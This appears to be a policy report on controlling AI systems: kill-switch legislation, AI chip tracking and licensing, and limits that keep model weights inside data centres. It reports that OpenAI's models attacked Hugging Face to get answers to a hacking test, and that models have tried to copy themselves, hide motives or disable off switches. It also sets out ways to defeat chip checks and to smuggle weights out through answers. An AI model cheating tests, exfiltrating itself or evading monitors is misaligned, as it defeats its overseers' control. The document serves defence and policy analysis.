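The early electromechanical locks took a four-digit code and later ones took six or twelve digits, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. Several versions also lock up after a limited number of wrong tries. This limit matters more than the length of the code. A machine could quickly try all million possible six-digit codes, but a thief who gets only ten guesses has one chance in 100,000. The radio link of Unitree's G1 had no such limit. A limit of ten tries would have given the researchers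 about one chance in 6,500, although it would also have let a prankster lock out the real controller by sending ten wrong values.

A thief may also try to bypass the lock, for example by connecting wires behind it. Designers at the Livermore weapons laboratory recognised in 1961 that this was the harder problem, and that it was better to make a weapon unusable after tampering than to try to build an indestructible lock. The Department of Defense describes two such features. A command disablement system lets a person deliberately disable essential components without violence, making the warhead inoperable. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. A disabled weapon still contains nuclear material that is dangerous in a thief's hands, just as the harvesters still contained valuable parts.

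The definitions, rough history and code lengths of these locks are public, but the detailed mechanisms, the workings of the tamper sensors and the results of any attempts to defeat them are secret. The Department of Defense acknowledges that it doesn't install every feature on every weapon. Outsiders therefore have to take the strength of the locks largely on trust, whereas anyone can buy a Unitree robot and test it. A famous story holds that the launch code for American missiles was once 00000000, but *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explained that this confuses PALs with other systems for controlling the use of nuclear weapons.

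The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, makes a modest claim for coded locks, describing them as a way to "delay" deliberate unauthorised use. Delay is valuable because American security rules require soldiers to take any action necessary to regain control of a stolen weapon immediately, and the lock gives them time to do so. A stolen household robot would not prompt a military response, so its lock would have to hold for as long as its contents were worth taking.

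A robot also has to work every day, unlike a nuclear weapon, which can go unused for decades. The weapon doesn't need to contain its unlocking code, but a robot that starts without help needs access to the key to its files. Its owner could instead enter a code at each start, as people do with their phones. This would protect the files if a thief took the robot while it was off, but much less if it was running. Automatic destruction is also hard to justify in a home, where a child could trigger it by knocking the robot down the stairs.

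### A bill to require shutdown switches for AI models

On July 23, 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a shutdown requirement for AI models themselves (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Earlier that week, OpenAI had disclosed that its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability (Semafor, *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*).

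The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

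Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Such incidents include at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its actions from a monitor, and a model pursuing a goal that nobody gave it.

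Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the draft bill would let the department order a shutdown after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The order would have to be proportionate, but the definition of an incident is broad enough that the department could act before anyone had died. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

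The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from its models, far less than the larger fine. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its models would take in more each day than the larger fine, though the government could also sue.

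It is unclear whether the bill would cover the incident that prompted it. The draft excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Arguably, the test stopped being controlled when the models broke into another company. The bill would be clearer if it covered any test whose effects reach outsiders.

The bill had not passed by August 6, 2026, when Lieu called for it to be passed before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Bills expire when a Congress ends, so if this one doesn't become law by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

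### Copies that the switch does not reach

Shutting down a data centre stops the copies of a model running there, but not a copy that a thief has already taken or that the model has placed on somebody else's computer. Semafor notes that models might copy themselves across the internet, hide their motives or disable an off switch, and that researchers have already caught them trying all three. An agent that copies itself faster than people can shut the copies down would defeat any such switch.

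Published weights create the same problem without any theft. A company that releases a model for download can stop its own service, but it can't stop the copies on users' computers. Even for a closed model, an emergency order under the draft would require the company to preserve the weights. This is sensible, because investigators need the evidence and the company may be able to fix the model, but someone could still steal the weights. DW points out that the law would also depend on the companies' cooperation, since they would operate the switches themselves. The draft provides for audits and inspections to check that a company has carried out an order.

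An emergency stop halts only one robot, and others may be running the same faulty skill. If a vendor has sold a dangerous skill to 1,000 households, it can either ask each household to press the button or stop all the robots from one server.

### Remote switches as targets

A server that can stop 1,000 robots is valuable to attackers because breaking into it would let them disable every robot. A single mistake on such a server can expose thousands of machines, as it did with the DJI vacuums. In 2021, a year before the jailbreak, Sick Codes presented flaws in tractor makers' online interfaces, and John Deere and others fixed some of the flaws, according to Fierce Sensors' *Sick Codes jailbreaks tractor at DefCon in right-to-repair move*. Locking thousands of harvesters during the few weeks of harvest could cost farmers their crops. A false stop command sent to a fleet of humanoids could make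 some of them fall on people.

Remote stops will nevertheless become more common. The EU's Machinery Regulation will require that a supervisor be able to monitor autonomous mobile machinery remotely and stop it safely, according to HMS Networks, which sells industrial communication equipment. Manufacturers could make this channel less dangerous by ensuring that it cannot be used to start or steer a machine. Each machine could also accept only stop commands signed specifically for it, so that a command stolen from one machine would not work on another. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the server that signs the commands.

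Manufacturers could borrow the two-person rule from nuclear security. The Department of Defense requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, each able to recognise when the other does something wrong. A robot company could let one employee stop a single machine but require two, with separate keys, to stop a whole fleet. This would slow the response to a real emergency, perhaps by a few minutes, so the company would have to decide whether a delayed stop or a wrongful one is worse for its machines. A short delay seems acceptable for a fleet of harvesters, but it might not be for humanoids that have begun attacking people.

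Customers also need a plan for a shutdown. The draft bill would require the Department of Homeland Security to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Its possible responses include switching to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A hospital that depended on one model would need such a backup just as much if an intruder ordered the shutdown.

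## AI chips that report their location or need a licence to run

A shutdown order cannot reach a copy of a model on somebody else's computers, but the copy still needs chips to run. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Running a large model takes specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, and a chip can't use the same time for two jobs. Even servers with Nvidia's A100 chips, which first shipped in 2020, have tripled in price and can cost up to $82,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. A thief could store a thousand copies of a model on a few shelves of hard drives, but running them all at once, with one such server each, would take about $82 million of hardware at that price.

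A government that controls the chips therefore has some control over what people can do with stolen weights. That control is weaker than a reader might expect from the $82 million figure, because a thief can rent chips by the hour and may need only one working copy, and small models run on a laptop. But training a leading model, or running millions of copies of one, takes so many chips that they are hard to hide.

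### How many chips smugglers move

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, who wrote a study of chip tracking with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

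Feldgoise stresses how uncertain such estimates are. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which gives a minimum for the trade, but nobody knows how much of it stays hidden. For every 100,000 chips detected, the true total would be 200,000 if half the trade is hidden and a million if 90% is. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

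In October 2026 an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that smuggling was "a drop in the bucket", citing court cases in which less than half of one percent of controlled products had been diverted. But court cases include only the smuggling that somebody caught. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was less dismissive before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

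A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the customer, and any of them can divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has few people to trace these shipments. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained. This is why there is interest in having the chips help to report their own location.

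### Timing a signal

Satellite positioning such as GPS is poorly suited to locating AI chips because the signals barely reach the inside of a data centre and a smuggler can fake them with a small transmitter. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommended measuring signal delays instead. Its paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much less precise than GPS but harder to fake and precise enough to enforce export controls.

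To start the check, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer in a known place, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns the signature. The server times this exchange and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot prepare the answer in advance and leave it on a computer near the server.

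Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, and the signal has to go both ways, so the greatest possible distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by that speed. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the exporter sold the chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds isn't there or on the Chinese mainland. A smuggler could speed up the reply with a radio relay, because signals travel through air at almost 300,000 km a second, but the chip would still have to be within 1,500 km of Singapore.

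Delays can only make the chip seem farther away. Cables take detours, routers hold messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If these account for 4 of the 10 milliseconds, a direct trip would have taken only 6, and the chip is within 600 km. The server can't separate these delays from the travel time, so it still calculates 1,000 km, which is correct as an upper limit. The chip's owner can add delay but cannot subtract any. A smuggler who moves the chip to Shenzhen can't hide the move by routing its answers through a computer in Singapore, because each message still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

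A slow reply narrows down a chip's location much less than a fast one. A round trip of 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested router. The server can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result. Measurements from several landmarks can also be combined, since each gives a circle that contains the chip, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. If every result stays slow, someone has to check the chip's location in person.

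The server measures the distance to whatever holds the key, which may not be the chip. A smuggler who extracts the key can install it on an ordinary computer in Singapore and ship the chip to Shenzhen. The computer answers every check within a millisecond or so, with a valid signature. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by quirks of its hardware instead of by a key. Their prototype recognised GPUs it had measured before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. The method would have to work across hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips, and keep working as they age.

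*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports demonstrations of the timing method on Nvidia's H100. The method can run entirely in software, and IAPS estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and operate for several years. That is far less than the price of the chips, although it doesn't include the cost of investigating chips that fail the location check.

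### Which checks are worth the money

The CSET researchers compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning and signal timing. They asked whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal timing met all four criteria. The rest failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

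The researchers compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and modelling how many diverted chips each method would find. In the simulations, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal timing, but the scenarios depend on assumptions about how smugglers behave, which nobody can observe well. Feldgoise expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. He would reserve physical inspections for following up suspicious results.

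The timing method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to CSET figures relayed by Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel 20 miles and back, so this accuracy requires a landmark very close to the chip. The method cannot reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres, and it doesn't show who is using the chip. If a Chinese company rents a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, the GPU passes every location check because it is in Malaysia.

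The same problem applies to stolen weights. A thief can rent chips under a false name and run the weights on them without the chips ever leaving their approved address. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without context, since a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good reason to regulate rental as well, which the Commerce Department began doing with remote access rules that took effect on November 19, 2026. It is a weaker argument against location checks, which address chips that cross the border.

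### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia introduced a tracking tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025, and it is already in use. A data centre installs a small open-source program on its servers, which sends readings from the GPUs to Nvidia's cloud service. The program works with three generations of chips, but only the newest two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, can provide remote attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). This attestation confirms that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration.

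On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the purpose is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery. It gave no starting date and has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

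The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia's spokesperson said in October that tens of millions were in service in approved countries, so the tool probably covers less than 1% of them, although the larger number may include other kinds of GPU. A smuggler can also leave the tool off the server. Nvidia would detect this only if it expected a report from every chip it had sold and followed up when one was missing.

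Ordinary monitoring software has already exposed some diverted chips by accident. The Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which the United States bars from export to China, inside the network of state-owned China Telecom. An Nvidia program that data centres use to monitor server health was responding to queries from outside the network. Tom's Hardware reports that Lava could not determine where the chips physically were.

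### Chips that stop without a licence

A location check can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. Offline licensing would disable a chip that lacks a valid licence. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), James Petrie described a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update.

In a licensing scheme, the chip creates a random number and its owner sends the number to a licensing body, which might be a government agency or the manufacturer. The licensing body checks who the owner is and where the chip should be, then signs a licence that contains the random number and permits a set amount of computing. The owner loads the licence onto the chip, which checks the signature using a public key stored in its firmware. The chip counts down the allowance as it works, and when the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows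 down until it gets a new licence.

The scheme is called offline because the chip never has to connect to the licensing body. The owner can carry the licence into the building on a memory stick, so a data centre with no internet connection could keep running. The chip is locked by default, like a nuclear weapon with a permissive action link, but the lock takes effect only when the current licence runs out.

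If a licence expires on a set date, a thief who controls the server can extend it by setting back the clock the chip relies on. A licence that expires after a set number of computations avoids this problem. The random number stops the owner from loading the same licence again every month.

Petrie judged that the H100 might already have the features this scheme needs, namely signature checks on firmware, protection against reinstalling an older version, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. He acknowledged that someone with the right equipment could defeat the scheme by physically attacking the chip. A spy agency might find it worthwhile to spend a week in the laboratory on one chip, but a smuggler with 10,000 chips for a data centre would need a method that works quickly on each of them. A firmware bug could provide one, because every chip would have the same bug.

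A milder form of licensing is already on the market. Intel has sold server processors with extra functions that stay off until the customer buys an activation. But those customers want to stay on good terms with Intel, and the rest of the processor works without the activation. Offline licensing for AI chips is still only a design. US Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting.

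A licence would restrict only the amount of computing a chip does, so a stolen model would run on a licensed chip as well as any other model does. The requirement would not affect chips without the mechanism, including GPUs already in service whose owners refuse the update and chips that Chinese companies design themselves. The licence would start to matter as older chips wore out or became too slow to be useful, which could take years.

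### A second processor in a sealed case

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would pair each AI chip with a secure processor that monitors the chip's work and checks it against a set of rules. Both would sit inside an enclosure that responds to tampering. Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

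The guarantees are flexible because the rules could change after the sale. One rule might cap the computing used in a single training run. Another might allow a model to run only after it had passed certain safety tests. The processor could sign a statement that the owner had followed the rule, without revealing the model or the data. Rival countries could in principle use such statements to check that both were keeping to an agreement, without letting each other's inspectors see their work. The designers want all the processor's code to be open source so that buyers can look for hidden functions.

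FlexHEG is much more ambitious than a licence, and it is also still a design. Tamper-responding enclosures already work in the security modules that banks use, but those modules produce little heat. A leading AI chip uses more than 1,000 watts, so its enclosure needs openings for coolant and thick power cables. It also needs openings for very fast data links to other chips, and an intruder might get in through any of them. Repairs are another problem, because a technician who opens the case to replace a failed part would set off the tamper response.

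The companion processor also has to identify what the chip is computing. Counting arithmetic operations is fairly simple, but telling whether they belong to a forbidden training run or a weather forecast is harder, especially if the owner disguises the work or splits it among thousands of chips. And whoever writes the rules needs to know in advance which computations are dangerous.

### The Chip Security Act

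Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a way to check where exported AI chips are. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a considerably softer version of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
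|---|---|---|
| First requirement takes effect | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What the exporter needs | Location verification on the chip | Any approved mechanism, including site audits, company statements or signal timing |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due after one year | Due after two years |
| If the study finds suitable ones | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
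| Illicitly acquired chips | Study ways to modify how they function | No instruction to require a kill switch |
| Waiver | None | Yes, if the burden on US competitiveness is too great, among other conditions |

The House amendment would let Commerce accept audits and company statements alone, without requiring any chip to report its location. It covers only chips abroad that are designed or marketed for AI data centres. It also doesn't direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

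Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises a similar text that a House committee passed in March 2026. The text calls for "periodic" audits, but Rehman points out that a company with advance notice can move the evidence before the auditors arrive, so inspections would have to be random or come at very short notice. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the act passes.

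In July 2026, senior senators planned to add the act, one bill on AI chip exports and another on chipmaking equipment to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks' office (*Tech*, 2026). In mid-November the three measures were still only under consideration, Newsroom America reported. On December 3, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed to enter the final package. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that the measures had changed little and that the text could appear within days. As of December 5 the act was not law, because Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

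Supporters argue that tracking would allow more exports. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that without tracking, BIS must choose between broad restrictions, which push customers towards Chinese chips, and generous approvals, which let more chips reach unauthorised users. The original Senate bill similarly suggests that trusted countries could receive larger and faster shipments if the chips were secure. This seems plausible if officials relax the rules in return, but the House amendment only asks them to recommend ways of doing so.

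The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, according to Newsroom America.

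Nvidia has since made tracking compulsory for its foreign customers, which supports Foster's account, because the company would be unlikely to do so if it believed tracking was infeasible. The association's word "untested" is still partly fair for signal timing, because a demonstration on a few H100s doesn't show that the method would work across every exported chip while smugglers try to defeat it. But by December 2026 the dispute was mainly about how well tracking would work and who should bear the cost.

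### Who else could use the off switch

Nvidia has objected most firmly to any mechanism that can disable a chip. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post arguing that kill switches and backdoors would be a gift to hackers. Supporters of the act reply that it doesn't contain a kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund overstates the text by claiming that the act "explicitly forbids" them. Under the House amendment, nothing in it should be read as directing Commerce to require a kill switch, but this doesn't prohibit one. The amendment also lets Commerce study and later require methods of preventing unauthorised use.

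The objection applies much more strongly to offline licensing, which is designed to stop chips. An attacker who steals the licensing body's signing key can issue unlimited licences and keep smuggled chips running forever. Stopping legitimate chips is even easier, since the attacker only has to keep the licensing body from issuing licences until every chip uses up its allowance. The 2026 shutdown bill would leave each AI company in control of its own shutdown switch, but a licensing body could stop every company's chips at once.

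The harm from a licensing outage would depend on how much work each licence allows. If a licence allowed a month of continuous work, a hospital that had renewed within the past week could keep its chips running through a three-week outage, but a stolen chip could also run for up to a month. An allowance of one day would stop the thief quickly but make any outage an emergency. Slowing unlicensed chips instead of stopping them would reduce the harm from an outage with either allowance, but a thief could keep using a stolen chip at the lower speed.

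Splitting the signing power among several organisations protects against a single thief or careless employee. Suppose a licence needs signatures from any three of five bodies. An attacker then has to steal three keys to forge a licence, or disable three bodies to prevent one from being issued. Requiring four signatures makes forging harder, but two failures are then enough to stop the chips. Requiring two makes forging easier, but it then takes four failures to stop the chips. Improving both protections requires adding more bodies and finding more people to trust.

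Foreign buyers also have to consider how the legitimate holder of the keys might use them. If all five bodies are American, a data centre in Malaysia or France can run only as long as the US government allows it, and a future administration could threaten to withhold licences during a trade dispute. Under the FlexHEG proposal, several countries could share control over the rules. That might reassure foreign buyers, but the US government would have to give up the power to stop a chip on its own.

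## Keeping model weights inside a data centre

Location checks and licences act on a thief's chips after the weights have left the laboratory. Stopping the weights from leaving would be better, and their size makes this easier than for most secrets. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, whereas a thousand-word answer takes up about 6,000. A laboratory can therefore limit how much data leaves the servers holding the weights, so that answers get through but copying the weights is slow. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes this idea in detail. The limit makes outgoing bandwidth a non-copyable resource, because any bandwidth a thief uses for weights is unavailable for answers.

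### Eleven days at one megabyte a second

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill one terabyte. If the data centre lets out one megabyte (a million bytes) a second, sending them takes:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

The cap only slows the theft, giving the laboratory 11.6 days to notice it and cut the connection. A thief can shorten this time by compressing the weights or sending them out by more routes, while a tighter cap would lengthen it.

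| Case | Data to send | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 1 MB/s | 11.6 days |
| Four bits per parameter | 500 GB | 1 MB/s | 5.8 days |
| 1.15 bits per parameter | 144 GB | 1 MB/s | 40 hours |
| One byte per parameter, ten exits | 1,000 GB | 10 MB/s | 28 hours |
| One byte per parameter, cap of 50 GB a year | 1,000 GB | 1.6 KB/s | 20 years |
| 1.15 bits per parameter, cap of 50 GB a year | 144 GB | 1.6 KB/s | 2.9 years |

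Models still work fairly well with four bits per parameter, so RAND advises laboratories to plan for a thief who takes only that much. It also recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at most a tenth of their size in memory, in case someone finds better ways to compress them.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. They then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as the original training used, and it scored 54.9% on a test of general knowledge, against 56.5% before compression. A larger model's score fell further, from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per parameter, but it got only a twentieth as much retraining. The researchers suggest that much bigger models might be compressed 100 times or more. They based this on how closely the compressed parameters matched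 the originals, and did not test whether such a model would still work.

A thief can also send the weights out through many servers at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. A separate cap on each server would hardly slow this down, so the laboratory has to limit the total outgoing data across all its connections.

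### Room for paying customers

A cap on outgoing data tight enough to make theft take decades would also block most of the laboratory's answers to its customers. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 30,000 bytes, which totals 3 terabytes a day, or about 35 megabytes a second. A cap of one megabyte a second would block 97% of that text. A cap of 35 megabytes a second would let it through, but a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the example model's weights in eight hours.

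In practice the thief has to hide the data inside ordinary-looking answers, because customers would notice gibberish. Brown and colleagues model the theft of 3.6 terabytes of weights by someone who controls 0.2% of the accounts and can use a tenth of the data those accounts receive. With text alone, their figures give about 6,000 days, or 188 days if the thief first compresses the weights 32 times. If the laboratory has a probability p of noticing on any given day, the probability that the thief finishes in T days is:

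(1 − p)^T

With p at 0.1%, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%. Nobody knows the real value of p, and compressing 32 times would damage the model. The small test model's score fell to 48.4% near that level. Services that also send pictures are more exposed, because pictures need far more bandwidth. If each user also receives one image a day, the theft would take 118 days without compression and less than four with it, under the same assumptions.

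The laboratory can compress its own traffic as well. Redwood Research proposes an inner data centre that holds the valuable model and an outer one that serves customers. Both also hold a weaker model, which the laboratory could accept losing, to predict what the valuable one will write. The inner data centre then sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, and the outer one reconstructs the answer. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) reduced text to about 3% of its original size by combining this method with shorter rewrites of the answers. That would reduce 35 megabytes a second to about one.

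They also tested a more extreme method. A small model outside the data centre asks the large model ten yes-or-no questions and then revises its own answer, so only ten bits have to leave the data centre. On the easier tests, this corrected 23% to 72% of the small model's wrong answers to questions that the larger models had got right. But much of the improvement came from the small model trying again. On one set of school maths problems, it corrected 23% with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions.

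Another defence is to check the answers for hidden data. A language model chooses its words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value. A trusted second computer can repeat the choices from the same starting value and look for words that don't match. Some mismatches occur without any tampering, because chips round numbers slightly differently. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues (2025) limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of what a thief could otherwise send. For a one-terabyte model with 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, they estimate that stealing the weights would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

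Redwood Research estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply stop every thief who doesn't get past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that limiting and compressing the traffic would at least be a useful defence. The main uncertainty is how much text a model will write over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights, and outsiders lack the figures to settle this. Some experts RAND interviewed thought output limits were extremely useful and would barely affect customers, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm customers.

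Even a good cap protects only large secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) points out that an operator can monitor and limit the answer channel but never close it, so small secrets can still leak. A private key, for example, may be only 32 bytes long. Know-how about training can be just as compact, and according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

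An intruder who cannot get the weights out might still use the model inside the data centre. Redwood Research considers this less harmful than theft of the weights, and the laboratory can end it by shutting the intruder out.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades a laboratory's defences into levels by the attackers they are likely to stop, whereas the FIPS levels for key-holding modules describe what a module must contain. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and proposed measures for each level. They describe these measures as a rough guide, not a formal standard.

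| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Encrypted weights, kept only on servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights; output limits for staff who run their own code on them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on all outgoing data; no personal devices near the machines |
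| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

For SL3, RAND gives the example of limiting staff output to less than 1% of the weights' size a year. The SL4 limit is looser, at perhaps 5% a year, because it covers every connection, including those that send answers to customers. For the one-terabyte model, 5% is 50 gigabytes a year. That is enough to serve only about 4,600 of the 100 million text users in Brown and colleagues' example, or about 150,000 if the laboratory compresses the answers to 3% of their size. A popular service would need a looser limit or many separate sites, and a thief who broke into several sites could combine the data leaked from each.

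*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out controls for the highest security level. They keep the weights on a network with no outside connections and physically limit the bandwidth at the boundary of the area that holds the weights. These controls suit a model that a laboratory uses only internally. A company that sells access to a model over the internet cannot fully disconnect it, and RAND said in 2024 that serving customers at SL5 would need more research.

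### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic introduced limits on the rate of outgoing data when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits preliminary and doesn't give the rate. Unusual bandwidth use can alert the company's security systems, which can then block the traffic. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until even an attacker who had compromised much of its network would find it very difficult to take the weights out undetected. It said it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

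The limits were among more than 100 new controls under the company's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. Another control requires employees who need access to the weights to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their permission expires automatically.

The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and insiders who lack access to the systems that process the weights. It excludes state attackers who specifically target Anthropic and insiders who have or can request access to those systems, so it doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal the weights. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to stop insiders in general.

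Outsiders have little evidence of how well any of this works. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably falls short of its own policy, though part of the dispute is about which insiders the policy covers. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the laboratories' RAND security levels are not public. RAND judged in a 2024 report that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Its lead author, Nevo, has since called for a national effort to reach that level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*.

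### Insiders who carry out a drive

A cap on network traffic does not stop someone from copying the weights onto a drive and walking out with it. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte, and copying the example model to a drive that writes one gigabyte a second takes 17 minutes. Brown and colleagues exclude this kind of theft from their calculations.

One remedy is to prevent most staff from reading the weights. Under SL3, RAND would let most researchers run or train the model through software that doesn't give them access to its files. Engineers who need full access could work in an isolated room where the computers' USB ports and wireless connections are disabled and guards stop anyone from bringing storage devices in or out. RAND suggests that at most 50 people be allowed into such a room and at most 20 be allowed to copy the weights.

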